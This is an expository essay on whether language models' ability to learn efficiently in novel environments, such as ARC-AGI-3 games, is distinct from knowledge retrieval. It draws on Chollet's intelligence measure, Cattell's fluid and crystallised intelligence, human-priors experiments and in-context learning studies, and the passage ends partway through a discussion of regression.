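# Whether Learning in Novel Environments Is a Distinct Capability from Knowledge Retrieval in Large Language Models

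## What do knowledge retrieval and sample-efficient learning mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its best-known strength is how much it has absorbed from its training data, such as dates, recipes, programming languages, the plots of novels and standard ways to solve an equation. People can also quickly learn to use an unfamiliar machine or play a new game, where stored knowledge helps little, by trying a few things and forming an idea of how it works. Researchers disagree about whether language models can do this too, whether it is a separate ability from drawing on stored knowledge, and whether larger models get better at both. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because "sample efficiency" refers to two different processes in a language model and "distinct" can mean at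 least four things.

### Weights and context

Anything a language model itself retains between conversations is stored in its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how strongly each unit of the network affects the others. Developers set the weights by training. In the long first stage, pre-training, the network receives text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the right tokens slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product of this process, because a network predicts sentences about Paris better if its weights encode where Paris is.

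The context is the text available to the model while it answers: the user's question, any examples or documents, the conversation so far, and the words the model has already produced. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, context acts through an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far, $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} v_i$, where the share $a_{ti}$ is proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})$ and $d$ is the length of the lists. A token therefore contributes more to the average when its key matches the current query. The weights that produce these lists stay fixed, but the lists also depend on the text, so the same network can behave very differently on different prompts.

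In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a prompt containing worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. In one task, which was to remove random symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples although no weights changed. They called this in-context learning, meaning a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt or the interaction history alone. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, leans toward recognition and describes in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pre-training.

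A base model continues text. A reasoning model has been trained further to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker rewards good attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever led to a reward more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published its method. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the company turned its base model V3 into R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with one reward for a correct answer and another for placing the reasoning between the right markers. During training, the model developed habits such as rechecking a step and trying another approach. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers began the next version with thousands of examples of readable reasoning,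 then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

A reasoning model differs from its base model in that its weights encode new ways of working and it writes intermediate results into its context, where later steps can use them. Writing these results takes test-time compute, which is computation done while answering rather than during training.

### Facts, procedures and documents

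Knowledge retrieval means producing an answer from facts, patterns or procedures that training stored in the model's weights. Some researchers would prefer a narrower definition that excludes procedures.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which training documents influence a model's answers. Removing each document and retraining the model to see what changes would take far too much computation, so they used a mathematical approximation. They applied it to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and to a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

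The answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. Instead, those documents tended to show how to do that type of problem, in formulae or code, and a document that influenced the model's answer to one slope problem usually influenced its answers to the others. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is "unlike retrieval".

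If retrieval means only looking up an answer, as they use the word, the evidence supports them, at least for school mathematics that these models could already do reliably. But a model that applies a familiar method to new numbers is using what it learned in training and has not found out anything about an unfamiliar world. If only memorised answers counted as retrieval, every correct sum with new numbers would count as learning, and the distinction would be useless for judging how a model copes with novelty.

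The broad definition also has a problem. Training may well have stored the procedure "make a guess, test it, revise it", but it would be unreasonable to call everything a model works out by following it retrieval. A workable distinction is whether the particular rule the model is using came from its weights or from what it has just observed. This is still hard to apply when the observations only select one of many rules that the weights already hold.

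Knowledge retrieval here means recalling what the model learned in training, without a search tool. It differs from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages in an external collection and puts them into the prompt. The model can then use information written after training ended, such as a report from this morning.

### A game with known rules and a game without

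Ask a language model how a knight moves in chess and it will answer correctly. Countless books and web pages explain the rule, pre-training has left it in the weights, and the question is enough to bring it out. The model need not touch a chessboard. (Playing chess well is another matter.)

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) built *ARC-AGI-3*, a collection of small games, to test people and AI systems on games they haven't seen before. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo action and a click on a chosen cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied only on core knowledge priors, the basic assumptions about objects, space, simple physics and agents that people share from early life.

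One of these games is labelled BP35. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists its rules. For example, pressing left moves the player one cell if that cell is clear, but a solid block on the left stops the player. Clicking a green support removes it. When gravity points up, the player rises into a clear cell above. A newcomer doesn't know any of these rules. They press a key and one patch of colour shifts, which suggests that the patch is the player. They press again and nothing happens, perhaps because of the block beside it. They click on something green and it vanishes. Each action uses up a move and rules out some explanations of how the game works. The player must also work out what counts as winning.

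BP35 is a novel environment, meaning an interactive task whose rules, and often whose goal, the learner has not met before and must discover. The learner builds a world model, a representation of how the environment works that it can use to predict what an action will do. Liu and colleagues write a world model as a list of mechanisms, each of the form "if condition $C$ holds for this state and action, then these variables take these new values". Exploration means choosing an action at least partly for the information it will yield, rather than only for its immediate reward. For example, the learner is exploring if it clicks on the green cell to see what happens, even if it also wants to clear a path, but not if it clicks only to clear a path.

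A language model cannot press keys itself, so it needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its notes or memory and submits its actions. Some harnesses are simple loops, and others are more elaborate. Among those that Liu and colleagues examined, one stores past visual experience for later use and another has the model write its account of the game as a runnable program. The harness may account for part of such a system's success, so saying "the model learned the game" can be imprecise.

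Stored knowledge does not drop out of the second case. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, separate a learner's model of one particular place, such as a mental map of New York, from more abstract models that carry over to new places, such as an understanding of physics. They describe learning as Bayesian updating over this hierarchy. After evidence $e$,

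$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)\cdots P(\Omega_n \mid \Omega_{n+1})$$

where $\Omega_1$ is the model of the particular environment and $\Omega_2$ and above are the abstract ones. The first factor measures how well a candidate model explains the observations. The rest measure how plausible it was beforehand, given everything more general that the learner believes. Good abstract knowledge concentrates belief on a few sensible candidates, and a few observations can then decide between them.

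Liu and colleagues found analogies to things outside the game in 37 of 144 human playthroughs and in 26 of 119 successful playthroughs by language-model systems. One person playing BP35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when the game behaved differently. Most real cases will similarly combine knowledge from memory with learning from the environment.

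### Learning in training and learning in context

Sample efficiency is how few examples, observations or actions a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A language model may gain this experience at two very different times, and researchers use the same term for learning at either time.

Language models learn much less efficiently from training data than humans do. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three. Developers routinely train models on trillions of words, at least 25,000 times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) addresses this gap by reporting on a competition to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears.

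Frank examined whether differences in how learning speeds up could explain the gap. He used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children produced between 8 and 36 months, and fitted a formula in which the odds that a child produces a given word grow with age $t$ as $t^{\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is 1, equal amounts of experience add equally to the odds, so doubling a child's age doubles them. A larger $\kappa$ means that later experience adds more. The estimates for the children ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at the low end, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds more than a thousandfold. He then trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their $\kappa$ values clustered around 1. One explanation he considers is that children learn to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. His evidence is a statistical fit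 rather than an intervention. Because it concerns small models whose weights are still changing, it cannot show what a far larger model does with a new word in its prompt.

Language models make much better use of data within a context than they do in training, though a substantial gap to people remains (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*). Lee, Zhang and colleagues measure efficiency by how fast a model's prediction error falls as it reads further into unfamiliar material, in this case computer code of a kind outside its training data. They altered the network so that it periodically stops and reprocesses the latest stretch of context to refine the stored keys and values, a step they call sleep. With two passes over each stretch instead of one, a model of 1.2 billion weights reached the ordinary model's error with 2.10 times less context, and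 with four passes it needed 2.39 times less.

Brown and colleagues describe training and in-context learning as nested loops. In the outer loop, training slowly adjusts the model's weights over a vast body of text. The inner loop runs within a single prompt, using whatever ability to adapt quickly the model developed in training. A model can therefore need a lot of data to learn during training and still learn quickly in context. Placing a trained model in a novel environment tests the inner loop.

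The loops are not entirely separate. In test-time training, software briefly trains the model's weights on the few examples in a task before the model answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) studies this method because models often struggle to learn novel tasks in context. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) distinguishes learning from context, which changes the input, from learning in weights, which changes the model. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that the effect of a context can be written mathematically as an adjustment to the weights in one part of the network, built up step by step as tokens arrive. This adjustment only describes the computation, so the weights themselves stay the same and none of the adjustment remains once the context is gone.

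### Four meanings of "distinct"

Retrieval and efficient learning could be distinct by definition. Knowledge is what a system has already learned, and sample efficiency is how much it learns from each example. The researcher François Chollet focused on efficiency when he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. But two quantities with different definitions can still rise and fall together in every system anyone builds, as the side and area of a square do, so we can't learn anything about actual language models from the definitions alone.

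Knowledge retrieval and sample-efficient learning could be distinct *in behaviour*. The evidence would be a dissociation, where a model is strong in one ability and weak in the other. For example, it might pass medical examinations but do badly at a simple game. A single case is weak evidence, because the game may just be harder than the examination. A double dissociation, in which another model does well at the game but fails the examinations, is more persuasive because no ranking of the tasks by difficulty explains both results.

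Knowledge retrieval and sample-efficient learning could be distinct in mechanism, meaning that the network uses different internal machinery for each. Lee and colleagues mention the induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the context and predicts that the same token will follow it again. The circuit needs at least two attention operations in sequence, and it can continue patterns that never appeared in training. Recalling a capital city, by contrast, draws on an association in the weights. Even if the mechanisms are separate, the difference may not show in behaviour if training strengthens both together. Completing a repeated pattern is also much simpler than working out the rules of a game.

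Finally, the two could be distinct in what improves them, whether through more training data, reinforcement learning, test-time compute or memory. Sleep is a small example, since the models that slept did worse than the ordinary model in the first stretch of text, where there was little context and prediction depended more on stored knowledge, and better as context accumulated. On a far larger scale, the ARC Prize Foundation holds that base models only memorise and interpolate, and that reasoning at test time, rather than more pre-training, let models adapt to new tasks. It also argues that reasoning models still work best where their base model already has wide knowledge, which links the two abilities.

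This last meaning is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which could raise a model's score in two ways. It may make the model better at investigating any unfamiliar game, or it may store solutions to so many kinds of game that few remain unfamiliar.

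## Why would learning efficiently be a different ability from knowing a lot?

Psychologists distinguished between these abilities in people long before language models existed. In 1941, Raymond Cattell proposed that intelligence consists of two general factors. Fluid intelligence is the thinking and reasoning that people rely on in new circumstances. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* summarises his other factor, crystallised intelligence, as accessible knowledge and the ability to gain more of it through familiar learning strategies. Cattell suggested that babies are born with fluid ability and use it to build crystallised ability as they encounter the world.

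His student John Horn illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who learned algebra at school can call the number of one-legged patients $x$ and write $x + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - x) = 100$. A child who has never learned algebra may notice that if half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, they average one shoe each, just like the one-legged patients. Both answer 100, so a tester who sees only the answer can't tell which method they used.

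In people, the two abilities are related but change differently with age. Reasoning declines over adult life while vocabulary keeps growing until the 60s, according to *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*. In a sample of 60 younger and older adults, *Fluid cognitive ability is a resource for successful emotion regulation* found much lower fluid ability in the older group and no significant difference in crystallised ability. Yet people with more of one also tended to have more of the other (a standardised coefficient of 0.51). *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* found that a single broad factor accounts for a sizable share of the differences in how people's abilities change with age.

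Cattell's account would explain the link, since people with more fluid ability should build up knowledge faster. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) tested this on 341 German pupils, assessed twice, a year apart. Fluid intelligence at the start did not significantly predict change in crystallised intelligence. This result does not support Cattell's explanation, though a year is a short time and a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

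These findings may not carry over to machines. People learn nearly everything they know within one lifetime, so a very knowledgeable person has usually been a fairly good learner. Developers can give a machine far more experience than any person gets, or write knowledge into it directly.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, connects his argument to Cattell's distinction. He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of how well a machine learns, because developers can produce skill in two ways. They can build in priors, which are the knowledge and assumptions the machine has before it begins to learn. For example, a programmer can write a table with the right move for every position in noughts and crosses. They can also supply so much training data that almost every case the machine meets resembles one in the data.

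The lookup table plays noughts and crosses perfectly without any learning. If someone adds a fourth row and column to the board, the table is useless, while a child who learned the ordinary game in ten rounds will probably adapt within a few more. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, warns that skill supplied by developers through built-in knowledge or training data hides how well a system generalises by itself.

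Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills follows from this argument. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this, but accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of it. Efficient learning can be a separate ability whether or not it counts as intelligence.

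The argument shows only that a skilled system may be a poor learner. A machine that knows an enormous amount could also learn very efficiently.

### Chollet's formula

In outline, Chollet's measure multiplies skill by the difficulty of generalising and divides by priors plus experience. In full, the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

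Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as success, and $\omega_T$ is the weight the evaluator gives the task. $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback through which the system learns. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system to that skill level and weights each by its probability $p_C$.

The other terms measure information by program length. Let $H(S)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $S$, and $H(S \mid U)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when given $U$ as input. If $U$ contains most of what is needed to write $S$, then $H(S \mid U)$ is small. Here, $S$ is the shortest program that performs the task with the required skill, and $M_0$ is the system before it starts learning.

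Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M_0)}{H(S)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that can name every capital city has no higher $P$ for a game about sliding blocks.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. If $M_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is what it observes then,

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \big[H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t)\big]$$

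An observation counts as zero if it gives the system no new information about the solution. But if the system doesn't learn a piece of information the first time and has to see it again, that information counts both times.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after one combines the system's priors with $R$, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations:

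$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, M_0)}{H(S)}$$

Chollet's formula for $GD$ gives the share that the training solution leaves unexplained, although his description in words gives the share it explains. If the simplest way to do well in training also works in the test, $GD$ is close to zero and success earns almost no credit.

For example, suppose a solution is 100 bits long and $\omega_T\theta_T$ is 1. A quick learner starts with 20 bits and takes in the other 80 the first time it sees them. A forgetful learner also starts with 20 but retains only half of what each observation reveals, so it must observe 160 bits in total. A well-informed learner starts with 90 and needs only 10 more. Suppose $R$ supplies half of what each learner lacks at the start.

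| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Forgetful | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Well-informed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The well-informed learner needs the least experience but gets the lowest score. Its priors and experience add up to the same total as the quick learner's, and it scores lower because it has very little left to work out. A user who only wanted the task done would prefer the well-informed learner.

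Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system. No program can find $H$ in general, because proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. The length also depends somewhat on the programming language, which matters when solutions are short. For a language model, calculating $H(S \mid M_0)$ would require finding the shortest program that can turn billions of weights into a solution. Chollet acknowledges this problem and calls for computable approximations.

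*ARC-AGI-3*, the collection of unfamiliar games, used a rough test to check that its games differed from each other. If a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end, the games were treated as probably too similar. Comparing games with each other is much easier than finding out how much a player already knows about them.

### Ten actions or five hundred

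A simpler example shows how learners with equal knowledge can differ in efficiency. Suppose a game follows one of 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely, and each action has two possible results. A player who always chooses an action that splits the remaining candidates in half will have 512 after one action, 256 after two, and a single rule after ten, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A player who tests one candidate at a time needs about 512 actions on average. Both players start with the same candidates and the same beliefs about them, and both draw the right conclusion from every result, so the difference comes only from how they choose their actions.

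Chollet's experience term would not distinguish these players, because it counts relevant information, and identifying one rule among 1,024 takes 10 bits by either method. An action that halves the candidates yields one bit, while the first test of a single candidate yields about a hundredth of a bit on average. An evaluator has to count actions to measure this difference. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, so a system can reason at any length between moves without penalty.

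One could object that the halving player does know something extra, a good strategy. Chollet counts assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence, separate from knowledge about the world, whereas Cattell's crystallised factor includes learning by familiar strategies. A language model that explores well using strategies it picked up in training could therefore count as an efficient learner under Chollet's classification and a knowledgeable one under Cattell's. But the halving player clearly learned the rule itself, since nothing it knew beforehand favoured that rule over the other 1,023.

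Knowledge about the world also reduces the number of actions a player needs. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and a player's familiarity with similar games cuts them to a thousand. If each action eliminates half the remaining candidates, the player needs about 10 actions to find the rule instead of about 20. A player who tests one candidate at a time needs about 500 actions on average instead of about 500,000.

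So an action count alone can't show which ability a player used. A player who finishes in ten actions may have started with 1,024 candidates and halved them with each action, or may have known enough to start with only 19 and tried them one by one.

In real games, a single action can have many possible results and eliminate far more than half the candidates, and the most informative action may be impossible until the player has crossed the board. The player's knowledge can also be wrong. If the true rule isn't among the thousand candidates the player kept, narrowing them down won't find it.

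### Nobody learns without assumptions

The main objection to treating learning and knowledge as distinct comes from Bayesian updating, in which a learner needs less evidence for a rule that was more plausible beforehand. If the true rule starts with a probability of one in a million, the evidence must favour it over the alternatives by a factor of 999,999 to make it as likely as all of them together. If the learner's background knowledge had given it a probability of one in a thousand, a factor of 999 would be enough. On this view, learning quickly largely consists of knowing beforehand which rules are plausible, so it is a mistake to draw a sharp line between the two abilities.

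The no-free-lunch theorems strengthen the objection because they show that every learner needs assumptions. Imagine four buttons, each of which either opens a door or does not, and a player who considers all 16 possible patterns equally likely. The player presses three buttons and all three open the door. Two equally likely patterns remain, one in which the fourth button opens the door and one in which it doesn't, so the player has learned nothing about the fourth button.

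*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves this for any algorithm and any number of cases. If every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes David Wolpert's 1996 version, in which every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all yes-or-no problems. How well an algorithm does depends on how well it fits the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this fit as a product of two lists of numbers, each with an entry for every rule that could be true.

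But the theorems don't show that fast learning requires a lot of knowledge, because they average over every possible world, and most of those worlds have no patterns. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that our experience is not like that, and that a general preference for simple theories is enough to make learning work in a world with structure. With that preference, the player at the door will expect the fourth button to open it too. The preference is an assumption, but it is much less to start with than a large store of facts.

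*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) distinguishes algorithms that receive only data from those that also take a model as an input. The theorems treat an algorithm as a fixed procedure of the first kind, so any assumptions must be built into it. Many standard algorithms are of the second kind, and the model contains the assumptions for that particular use. One can therefore change the assumptions without changing the procedure, or the reverse.

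The two players with 1,024 candidates are an example of the reverse, since they shared their assumptions but one needed about fifty times as many actions. A Bayesian can accept this, because Bayes' rule determines what to believe after an observation but not which observation to seek. A player also has to think of the candidates. Choosing observations and thinking of candidates could be a distinct ability, but the objection does mean that nobody can detect it from speed alone, because a better prior also makes a learner faster.

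### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed depends on prior knowledge. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders and platforms, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. They also made versions that hid or contradicted particular assumptions a player might make, but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest route to the door the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than once. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but not what the goal was. They had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing.

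| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures (for example, coins for enemies) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
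| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Recognising the objects had helped players guess the goal. Nearly everyone who played the original took the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Players did worse with misleading pictures than with no pictures, as one would expect if they were relying on what keys and enemies usually do.

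Hiding all the visual cues about objects made players about eleven times slower, and they moved around almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment to $2.25. If the people who quit were slower than those who stayed, the 20-minute average understates the effect. These players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. In separate versions, sideways gravity and reversed keys each raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

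To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave similarly altered versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement-learning program that had no experience of the world. The program took roughly 4 million actions to solve this game, which people solved in about 3,000. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers hid the meaning of objects, their locations or the difference between solid and empty space. This suggests that people slowed down because they could no longer use their knowledge. The check is limited, because the full game was too hard for the program and the averages cover only five successful runs per version.

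The program did need nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its type of neural network, which is designed to treat similar patches of an image as meaning similar things, so the supposedly blank program started with a prior too.

Prior knowledge can also make people explore too little. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found rewards in the empty space and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

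These results conflict with the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that domain knowledge does not limit human reasoning as it does that of language models. People took more than twice as long to finish the browser game when they couldn't recognise a key or a spike. They still finished in 4.3 minutes without being told what any of the blocks did, much faster than a program that needs millions of actions. Much of that speed probably comes from more general assumptions, such as that a distinct object is worth investigating, since players slowed down further when the blocks were hidden among decoys.

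Some of these general assumptions belong to core knowledge, which Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists have studied in infants. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, while rapid recognition of particular objects develops at around 18 to 24 months. The assumptions that appear earliest also mattered most in the researchers' game. This match is suggestive, but it comes from a single game.

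### Holding prior knowledge equal

Chollet answers the Bayesian objection by accepting that learning needs priors and controlling for them. He considers it impractical to measure priors fully, so he recommends comparing systems with similar ones. To compare machines with people, he proposes tasks that require only core knowledge, which for him includes counting and basic arithmetic. A machine may have this knowledge too, but knowledge of other subjects, such as history, should give no advantage.

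A test designer can control what knowledge a task requires, but not what other knowledge a player brings to it. The ARC Prize Foundation found an example when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the foundation's earlier grid puzzles. These represent colours as numbers, and the prompt didn't name the test or say which number stood for which colour. Yet in its reasoning, the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. This one example shows that the puzzles failed to limit Gemini to core knowledge, but it doesn't show that Gemini recalled the solution, because a model can know a puzzle's format without having stored its answer.

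Human players also bring more than core knowledge. Dubey and colleagues point out that people have habits from other video games, such as expecting a goal and expecting progress to lie upwards or to the right. The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* try to avoid resemblances to existing games, but an adult still knows what a level is, and that a short, easy one at the start is probably meant to teach the controls. Comparing a person with a model on such games therefore means comparing two learners with different and unknown amounts of relevant knowledge.

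The alternative is to count the priors, but the count depends on when we say learning begins. If it begins before pre-training, the network has almost no priors, and the relevant part of the trillions of words it trains on counts as experience. The score then measures the whole process that produced the model, in which learning is slow. If learning begins with the first frame of the game, everything in the weights is a prior, and the score measures only what the trained model does next. The same problem arises for people, whose learning could be counted from birth or from when they sit down to play.

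When a trained model is tested in a novel environment, the first frame is the natural starting point. The evaluator must then estimate how much of what the model learned in training is relevant to the game. The number of words in the training data would be far too high an estimate, because most have nothing to do with moving coloured cells around a grid. Asking the model what it knows about such games could give too low an estimate, because it may have useful habits it can't describe.

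An evaluator could avoid the count by adapting the browser game's method and having the same model play several versions of a game that differ only in which familiar cues they contain. Any drop in performance would show how much the model had relied on those cues, but not how much relevant knowledge it still had in the hardest version. The model's cues may also differ from the ones people use. A model that receives the screen as a list of numbers might miss an object that is obvious to people and detect a numerical pattern that they would not see.

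## Can a model learn a new rule from its prompt, or does it only recognise a familiar one?

Learning from a prompt is easier than learning from a game in that someone has already chosen the material, so the learner doesn't have to explore. It is also easier to study, because researchers can change one thing in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled seventeenth. A model that labels the seventeenth correctly may have inferred from the sixteen examples which reviews get which label. This is task learning, which means using the prompt to acquire a mapping or rule that training did not supply. But the model may instead have recognised the prompt as sentiment classification, a task that appeared many times in its training data, without using the information about which review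 had which label. This is task recognition, which means using the prompt to identify which already learned task applies.

### Examples with the wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples in the prompt random labels, so that a positive review might be marked "negative". A model relying only on these pairs could not have learned the task, yet performance barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped by showing the models the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout of an answer. When the models had no other clue to the labels, even replacing them with random English words worked better than leaving them out.

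A model can therefore do well on a prompt full of examples without learning from the pairs. Sentiment is too familiar a task to require such learning, so it doesn't show whether the model could learn from the pairs if it had to.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared three versions of the same prompts.

| Labels | Example | What the model can use |
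|---|---|---|
| Correct | "A great film" is positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "A great film" is positive or negative by chance | Recognition only |
| Abstract | "A great film" is 1, with no description of the task | Learning |

The abstract labels needed some care, because even numbers have associations from training (models tend to treat 0 as negative). Pan and colleagues therefore chose a new random assignment of numbers to classes for every test case. They define recognition as prediction in which the pairing makes no difference:

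$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the new text, $y$ is its label, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the example texts and labels. The prediction on the left can depend on how the example texts and labels are paired, whereas the one on the right depends only on the collection of texts and the collection of labels.

The experiments covered 16 datasets and three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. With random labels and eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat chance by about 10 percentage points, but accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or saw more examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, while large models improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract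 labels as with the correct ones. These different effects of model size suggest that recognising a familiar rule and learning a new one are separate abilities.

But the abstract labels require only a little learning. Once a model has recognised that the examples differ in sentiment, it must work out that the labels track sentiment rather than topic or length, though training has made sentiment an obvious candidate. It then needs to learn only whether positive is 0 or 1, which is one bit of information. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with abstract labels improved less as models grew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the prompt to concepts it already has.

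Learning a new rule and recognising a familiar one may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both abilities during pre-training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. Two small models, combined adaptively, outperformed one with more than twice as many weights.

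### Choosing a known line or fitting a new one

Nobody knows exactly which tasks a large model's training text contains, so it is hard to prove that a task in a prompt is new. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on linear regression alone. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. Each example has eight random inputs, $x$, and a target, $y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$. Here $w \cdot x$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The prompt gives up to 16 examples with the same $w$, and the model predicts each target from the examples before it.

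The researchers drew $M$ hidden lists at random, trained a transformer on those lists only, and then tested it on fresh ones. They wanted to test an earlier theory that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over tasks from pre-training, in which examples only help the model find the right one. A learner that follows this theory exactly, and gives the $M$ training tasks equal prior probability, would estimate the hidden list as

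$$\hat{w}_{\text{discrete}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(l)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)}\; w^{(i)}$$

This is a weighted average of the training tasks. The inner sum measures task $i$'s error on the targets seen so far, and the exponential gives tasks with large errors tiny weights. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the training task that fits them best.

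A learner that expects any list of numbers, with values near zero more likely, would use ridge regression instead:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

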